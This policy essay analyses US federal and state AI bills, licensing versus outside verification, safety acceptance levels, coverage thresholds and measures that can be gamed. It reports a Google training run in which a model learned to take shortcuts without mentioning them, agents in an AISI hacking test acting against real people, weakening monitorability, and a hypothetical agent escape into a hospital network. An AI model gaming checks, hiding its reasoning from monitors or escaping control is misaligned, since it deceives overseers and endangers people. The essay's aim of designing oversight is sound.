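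Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has tried to define the least that Congress should accept. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, set three minimum conditions:

- the government, not the companies, sets binding safety standards;
- independent evaluators must audit advanced models, including before companies use them internally;
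- states can add stronger rules.

The letter says that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The point applies equally to the September accord, which came after the letter.

The SAFE AI Act meets all three conditions, if government evaluators count as independent auditors. The revised FRONTIER Act has independent verifiers and leaves stronger state laws alone, but it fails the first condition because it has no binding federal standards. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) had given the July version a similarly mixed review. The MONITOR Act should meet the first condition if the regulator has to publish the standards behind its approvals. If the regulator can decide each case without published standards, companies still have no standard to follow.

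These conditions don't require a company to be able to carry out an order. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down. It would also make them report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. An emergency order depends on the ability to shut systems down. A Secretary can order a company to stop an AI agent that has copied itself to other people's computers, but the company may have no way to do it. Developers should have to test the shutdown regularly, including on copies running outside their main data centres.

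Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill would go furthest. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). With a ban, officials would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable, but they would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone had finished building it. They would therefore need the same tests and access to unreleased models as under the other bills.

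Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has outlined a framework for legislation and executive action. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says the framework rests on six principles and covers catastrophic risks and other harms from AI.

### The case against licensing

A licence requirement delays safe models as well as dangerous ones, and the length of the delay depends heavily on how many staff review them. Suppose developers want to release 30 advanced models a year and a team needs six weeks to review each one, which allows about eight reviews a year. Two teams could review 16 models, adding 14 to the queue every year, while four teams could keep up. A legislature that requires licences without funding enough reviewers is slowing releases, and it should do so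 only if it intends to.

A deadline for the regulator helps only partly. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, as it should for a safety case, officials can still block a model by doing nothing. The law should let the company go to court for a decision within, say, two weeks, and require the regulator to explain what evidence is still missing.

Political misuse is the more serious worry. Officials who control a licence could hold up a company because its chatbot criticised the president, or because a rival had better connections. They could hide the motive by raising an ordinary safety question. China's government uses the same filing process to check for dangerous instructions and for unwelcome political opinions. A US statute should therefore list the risks that can justify refusal and rule out a model's lawful political speech as a reason. It should also give the decision to officials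 the president can't easily dismiss, although recent disputes over presidential control of independent agencies make that protection uncertain.

But rejecting a licensing law would not remove the danger of political misuse, because the Commerce Department can already force a company to withdraw a model. That power probably has fewer published limits than any of these bills would impose. Without a well-written licensing law, companies may in practice face an unwritten licensing requirement.

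### The case against outside verification

Verifiers can increase the number of people checking AI models without making them all federal employees. They can pay market salaries, and one developer's verifier doesn't have to wait for another's to finish. Their weakness is that they need customers. Under the July bill, the developer would hire its own verifier, an arrangement that produced false pollution audits in Gujarat.

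A federal licence for verifiers wouldn't solve this by itself. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies that judged their mortgage securities, and the US securities regulator had officially recognised those agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Falling house prices explain part of that figure, but the agencies also knew that a bank could take its business to a more generous competitor.

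The remedies tested in Gujarat would help here too. The regulator could also publish how often the verifiers' results differ from its own tests of the same models. That would help even with too few verifiers for random assignment, because a verifier that repeatedly missed what federal testers found would risk losing its licence.

### When the tests are missing

Both systems need tests, and for some of the worst risks good tests don't exist. A regulator can measure how often a model breaks into simulated networks, but it has no comparable test for whether a model will deceive its developer in a year's time. Without one, a regulator may refuse licences arbitrarily or grant licences that mean very little, and a verifier may hide the same uncertainty behind confident language.

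Imperfect tests can still be worth using, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, five of them dangerous. A test flags four of the five, but also ten of the 95 safe ones. Under a licence, all 14 flagged models have to wait. Under an emergency power, officials must prove that a danger is imminent, and they can do so for only two of the dangerous models.

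| | Licence | Emergency power only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models stopped, of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Safe models delayed, of 95 | 10 | 0 |

The licence stops two more dangerous models but needlessly delays ten safe ones. If each delay costs $200 million, the total is $2 billion, and the licence is worthwhile if a dangerous release would do more than $1 billion of damage on average. These numbers are invented, but $1 billion is also the damage at which the states start to call a risk catastrophic. A licence is therefore easier to defend for models that could cause a catastrophe than for models that could do only minor harm. The calculation also depends on the test being reasonably good. If it caught only one dangerous model in five, it would still delay the ten safe models, and the other four dangerous ones would go on sale with federal approval.

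This favours a narrow licensing requirement and broad verification. Developers would need approval for a model that crosses a published threshold for dangerous capabilities, or for an advanced open-weight model that nobody could recall after release. Other frontier models would need a verifier's report but no licence. If no adequate test existed for a severe risk, the regulator could approve a limited release with close monitoring, or refuse until the developer had better evidence. The regulator should say openly that its decision was a judgement rather than a measurement.

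### What happens to the bills in January

Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help Trahan and Schiff get hearings, but Republican support will still be important because President Trump would have to sign any bill unless two thirds of both chambers overrode his veto. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, while Trahan is still talking to Obernolte about joining the revised FRONTIER Act, according to Hashim and colleagues. Until one of these bills passes, frontier developers in the United States will have to plan their releases around state laws, a voluntary accord and an export power whose criteria for AI models they may not be able to read.

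## Drafting the same requirement for four different systems

The federal bills would let someone stop a dangerous model, but a regulator would still have to write down what counts as safe enough. Most of the laws and bills on AI require the developer, in some form, to show before release that it has found the serious hazards and reduced them to a stated level. The wording of the common clause below is illustrative, as are the acceptance levels and worked examples.

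> A developer must not release a covered system, or use it in its own work, until the developer has looked for serious hazards and shown that each is within the limit the regulator has set. An independent checker must confirm the result. The developer must show this again after any event on the regulator's list. From the start of training, the developer must contain the system well enough to test it safely.

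The regulator sets the limit, so a developer can't choose a lenient one in order to pass, as it can under California's SB 53. The words "use it in its own work" cover internal use before release.

The last sentence is there because testing can itself do harm. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

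### The detail for each system

The clause is too vague to follow without further detail, which has to differ by system. This table takes one hazard for each.

| System | Hazard | Measure | Acceptance level | Checker | Events that require a new check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model | Agents break out and attack other computers | Escapes from a copy of the company's systems, when testers tell the model to escape | None in 3,000 varied attempts, and none when testers switch off any one safeguard | Evaluators assigned by the regulator | More training, new tools, wider access, or a real escape; otherwise every six months |
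| Diagnostic image reader | It misses a collapsed lung | Share of collapsed lungs it finds, and share of other X-rays it marks by mistake | At least 90% found, with 95% confidence; at most 15% marked by mistake | The device regulator, using X-rays the maker hasn't seen | Retraining outside the approved plan, a new type of scanner, or worse results in use |
| Self-driving system | It hits a person crossing a dark road | Collisions that a careful driver would have avoided | None in 3,000 varied crossings, with a limit on needless hard braking | The vehicle authority, which chooses some crossings and repeats some on a track | A change to detection or braking, a new region, or a serious crash or near miss |
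| Hiring tool | It rejects qualified people from one group more often | Share of qualified applicants it puts forward, by group | The lowest group's share is at least 90% of the highest group's | The labour regulator, which samples files and assigns a tester if in doubt | Retraining, a new kind of job, or a different underlying model; otherwise every year |

For the frontier model, 3,000 attempts without an escape would give 95% confidence that the true escape rate is below about one in 1,000, if the attempts are independent and resemble real use. That isn't reassuring for a model that carries out millions of tasks a day, so the rule about switching off safeguards matters more. It comes from aviation, where no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, and a tester can check it without estimating a tiny probability. It works only if the safeguards are separate, since two monitors built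 on the same model may miss the same thing.

A frontier model's other serious hazards each need their own line in the regulation. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack with or without the model, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate. Suppose 6 of 60 novices succeed without the model and 9 of 60 succeed with it. The model seems to add five percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 7 to plus 17. A limit of "no more than ten points" should apply to the top of that interval, so this model would fail. Otherwise a developer could pass by running a trial too small to detect an effect.

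The law has to specify how likely a harm may be, as well as how large. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A developer and a regulator could agree that a model might do $2 billion in damage and still disagree about whether a one in 10,000 chance of that damage counts as a threat.

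The clause for the X-ray tool is the easiest to write, because doctors can establish the right answers. The words "with 95% confidence" mean that the tool has to score above 90% on the test. If the test includes 400 collapsed lungs, the tool has to find about 371 of them to show that its true detection rate is at least 90%. The maker can reduce this margin by testing on more X-rays of collapsed lungs.

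The self-driving clause depends on the regulator's approved definition of a careful driver. The limit on needless braking stops a manufacturer from passing with a car that brakes at shadows. Uber delayed hard braking in its test cars because it feared false alarms, so the two limits have to apply to the same software version.

The obvious measure for the hiring tool, the four-fifths rule, would be the wrong one. US agencies adopted this rule of thumb in 1978. It compares an employer's selection rates for each group and treats a rate below four fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign. Suppose 500 people apply from each of two groups, and 250 in each group are qualified.

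| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2's rate as a share of group 1's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants put forward, of 500 | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Qualified applicants put forward, of 250 | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The tool meets the four-fifths rule because it puts forward 60 unqualified people from group 2. A qualified person from that group is still only half as likely to be put forward as a qualified person from group 1. Measuring the rates for qualified applicants separately shows this, but somebody has to decide who is qualified. Recruiters who can't see the tool's scores could do this for a sample of applicants, although they may be biased too.

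### What belongs in the statute, the regulation and the standard

If the legislature put the whole table into a statute, it would have to pass a new law to change the number of test crossings. If it enacted only the common clause and left the rest to a standards body, engineers would decide how much risk the public should bear. The text can be divided like this:

| Text | What it contains | Example for the frontier model | Who changes it | Latest review |
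| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | The duty, who has it, the kinds of hazard, the regulator's powers and the penalties | No release until the developer has shown that escapes are within the limit | The legislature | Every five years |
| Regulation | Acceptance levels, rules on checkers, and events that require a new check | No escape in 3,000 attempts | The regulator, after public comment | Every year for frontier models, every three years for the others |
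| Standard | Test methods, sample sizes and records | How to copy the company's systems and how long testers must try | A standards body or expert group, subject to the regulator's acceptance | Every year, or when a test stops being informative |

The acceptance level belongs in the regulation because it is mainly a judgement about other people's safety, and voters can hold a government responsible for it. The method for measuring escapes is mainly a matter of engineering. Schuett and colleagues worry that specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. This split addresses that worry because the most specific text is also the easiest to replace.

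Tests of language models go out of date especially fast. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, in 2020, the year the test came out, and that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their results. A statute that named MMLU would now require a test that can barely distinguish one frontier model from another.

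A standard should stay in force past its review date until the regulator replaces it. If it expired whenever its reviewers ran late, developers would be left with duties that nobody had spelled out, as happened in the EU. The regulator should also be able to tighten a frontier limit within weeks of a serious incident, but should have to give public notice before loosening one.

A good standard still won't suit every product, so the law should permit alternatives:

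> A developer may use a different test if it first shows the regulator that the test finds the same hazards at least as reliably, but it must still use the same acceptance level.

Suppose the maker of the image reader wants to test it on artificial X-rays, which are cheaper than real ones. The regulator could ask for ten versions of the tool with deliberate faults. If real X-rays reveal eight of the faults and artificial ones reveal only five, the regulator should reject the cheaper test. If both reveal the same eight, it could accept the cheaper test and publish its decision, so that smaller companies can use the test too.

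No standards body has a finished standard for frontier models that a regulator could adopt. AISI plans to develop best practice with companies, and this work could later inform formal standards, but AISI says it isn't trying to impose requirements. Until formal standards exist, the regulator would have to publish its own interim test methods.

### Who has to comply

Use is a good basis for covering three of the four systems, because both the company and the regulator know when software is sold to read X-rays, drive cars or screen job applicants. But the legislature has to define the use narrowly. A Texas bill, HB 1709, covered AI decisions with a "material impact" on access to a job. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a small business could plausibly have needed an impact assessment under the bill just to advertise a vacancy on social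 media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The clause for hiring tools should cover software that scores, ranks or rejects applicants, but not software that helps write the job description.

A frontier model isn't built for one particular use, so legislatures have mostly relied on the computing power used in training to decide which models to regulate. California, for example, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year fell below this threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. The disclosure appears in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026).

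Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that better algorithms had produced much of the recent progress. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also thinks relying only on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If he is right, this gap is separate from the one created by SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

California's law may still cover Anthropic despite the company's statement. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" is compatible with Anthropic's largest models exceeding the threshold, and one such model is enough for the law to cover a developer. But a threshold that misses most of a leading company's new models is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

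Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the technology investor David Sacks objects that this threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley.

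Both sides have a point, because algorithms are improving while computing power gets cheaper. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below even Anthropic's lower threshold. Meanwhile, more small companies could afford to train models that were above the threshold but no longer near the frontier. Any fixed threshold would therefore miss some dangerous models and cover more and more ordinary ones.

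Computing power is also getting harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computing power a developer uses to generate training data with another model. Models can perform better when they use more computing power to answer a question, and a threshold based on training doesn't count that power. In September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

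Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover companies instead of models. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare frontier developers to banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. A law about the whole company can also cover the theft of an algorithm or sabotage by an employee, which have little to do with the properties of any one model.

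Another advantage is that the law doesn't have to define a "new model", which would be hard because developers constantly retrain models, combine them and give them new tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company report any major new capabilities it has found at regular intervals, and report separately before a decision that could greatly increase capability or risk. The six-month check in the frontier clause follows the same idea, so a developer can't avoid it by describing each change as minor.

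One objection they discuss is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. This reply is convincing for large companies.

The more serious objection is that a company that spends much less could build something dangerous. A spending threshold would miss a company with $200 million and a better algorithm, or one that releases a modified open-weight model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread widely.

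A law that covers AI systems based on their capabilities would target the danger directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would reward developers for not testing for those capabilities. A company that never tests whether its model can break into networks can say it doesn't know the law applies. Capability is also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which draws on tests of public models at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI.

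Legislatures can also combine these thresholds. California's SB 27, a bill introduced on 8 December 2026, covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors. Requiring both conditions keeps small companies out, while requiring either one would cover more of them. The difference shows up with four invented developers:

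| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly spending | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ and $1 billion | Over 10²⁵ or $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B | 8 × 10²⁵ | $3 billion | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| C | 2 × 10²⁵ | $200 million | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| D | 5 × 10²⁴ | $40 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

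The "or" version suits the duty to look for hazards, because failing to cover developer C could lead to serious harm and a first round of tests need not be expensive. C's further duties would depend on the results. If its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack or help to make a weapon, C would file the results and have no further duties until its next check. This answers much of Sacks's objection. It also removes the incentive to avoid testing, because C has to test its model whatever it expects to find.

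Developer D would still fall outside the law, so the regulator needs the power to test any released model and to designate its developer as covered if the model crosses a published danger threshold. For an open-weight model, designation may come too late to stop copies from spreading, and none of these coverage rules fully solves that problem.

### When the measure improves and safety does not

Covering the right developers won't help if they can pass the test without reducing the hazard. Google reported an example in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The company penalised a model in training for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying an automatic check without doing the task properly. It accidentally applied the same penalty to the reasoning the model wrote down before answering.

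Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Talk of shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions give an accurate count, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would be 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46. An inspector who only searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would conclude that the model had become much more honest.

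This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any model it released. But in a comparable run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often after its reasoning was hidden from the training process as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty trained the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

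Regulators will often want to use that reasoning as evidence, because developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system "monitorable" to the degree that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make this possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

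A fall in reported misbehaviour may therefore mean only that the monitor has got worse. Suppose a developer plants 100 examples of bad behaviour each month to test its monitor. In January the monitor catches 90 of them and raises 45 alarms about real cases. In June it catches 60 and raises 36. Alarms have fallen by a fifth, but the estimated number of real cases, which is the number of alarms divided by the share of planted examples caught, has risen from 50 to 60. This estimate is reliable only if the planted examples are about as hard to catch as the real cases.

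Limits on capability can mislead in a similar way. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies pace their work with common limits based partly on "pretraining loss". This measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarises three drawbacks that Kaplan raised in reply. Loss doesn't reflect improvements from the later training. Developers can shift it by changing the training setup or the evaluation format. A limit on loss could also push developers towards more of the later training, which may be more dangerous.

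OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's o3 had a higher, and therefore worse, loss of about 0.902 but scored 149. A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

In each case, the number improved or stayed within bounds for a reason that had little to do with safety. A drafter can look for that weakness by asking what the cheapest way to pass would be:

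| Weak wording | Cheapest way to pass | Better wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The model's reasoning shall contain fewer references to shortcuts." | Train the model not to mention them | "The model shall take fewer shortcuts, as shown by checks of its finished work." |
| "The number of monitoring alarms shall fall." | Use a weaker monitor | "The developer shall report alarms together with the share of planted cases that the monitor caught." |
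| "The model's loss shall not fall below 0.89." | Put more effort into later training | "The developer shall pause when the finished model crosses any of these capability limits." |

Better wording helps only until developers start training for the new measure, so the standard should bar them from training on the test or on the evidence that a monitor reads. The checker should also keep at least one measure secret. If results improve on the published measure but not on the secret one, the developer should have to explain the difference before release.

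A ban on training against written reasoning needs an early review date. The ban protects useful evidence today, but AISI's findings suggest that this evidence could lose its value whatever developers do. The regulation should require developers to show that their monitoring works, and the standard should specify which evidence the monitoring should use.

### Two developers under the frontier clause

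Suppose Company P wants to comply only on paper. It lists 200 hazards, most of them trivial. It runs 3,000 tests in which it tells its model to escape, but it uses nearly the same instructions each time and gives the model no tools. The model never escapes, and P reports a perfect result.

Under SB 53, P could argue that it had followed its own framework. The frontier clause would be harder to satisfy, because the standard requires varied attempts and the evaluators repeat some of them with better tools. If the model escapes in their tests, P can't release it. Even if it doesn't escape, P hasn't shown what the clause requires, and the regulator can refuse release without proving that the model is dangerous.

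The evaluators need enough access to find this out. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. A law should give every evaluator that right and give the regulator the unredacted report.

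Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That would be a good minimum for the regulation to require. P could still leave out a serious hazard without being caught if the evaluators didn't think of it themselves, so the evaluators should write their own list of hazards before they read P's.

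Company Q tests its model properly, using capable attackers. The model never escapes in 3,000 attempts, and it passes again with each safeguard switched off. The evaluators agree, and Q releases the model, though nobody has tested a large group of agents. Three months later, a customer has 200 copies work together, and they find a weakness in a supplier's software and break into a hospital's computers.

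Q complied with the requirement, but its system still failed. The regulator shouldn't fine Q for the escape itself, because a developer that expects a fine whatever it does has less reason to test carefully or report quickly. But Q should have to stop the agents, warn the hospital, keep the logs and pass a new check before it restores the service. It should also compensate the hospital, which shouldn't have to bear the cost just because Q passed the test. A fine would be right if Q had seen signs of the weakness and ignored or hidden them.

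The regulator would then have to correct the test. After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. In Q's case, the regulator could add groups of agents to the test method within weeks and order every covered developer to run the new test, including developers whose models are already on sale.
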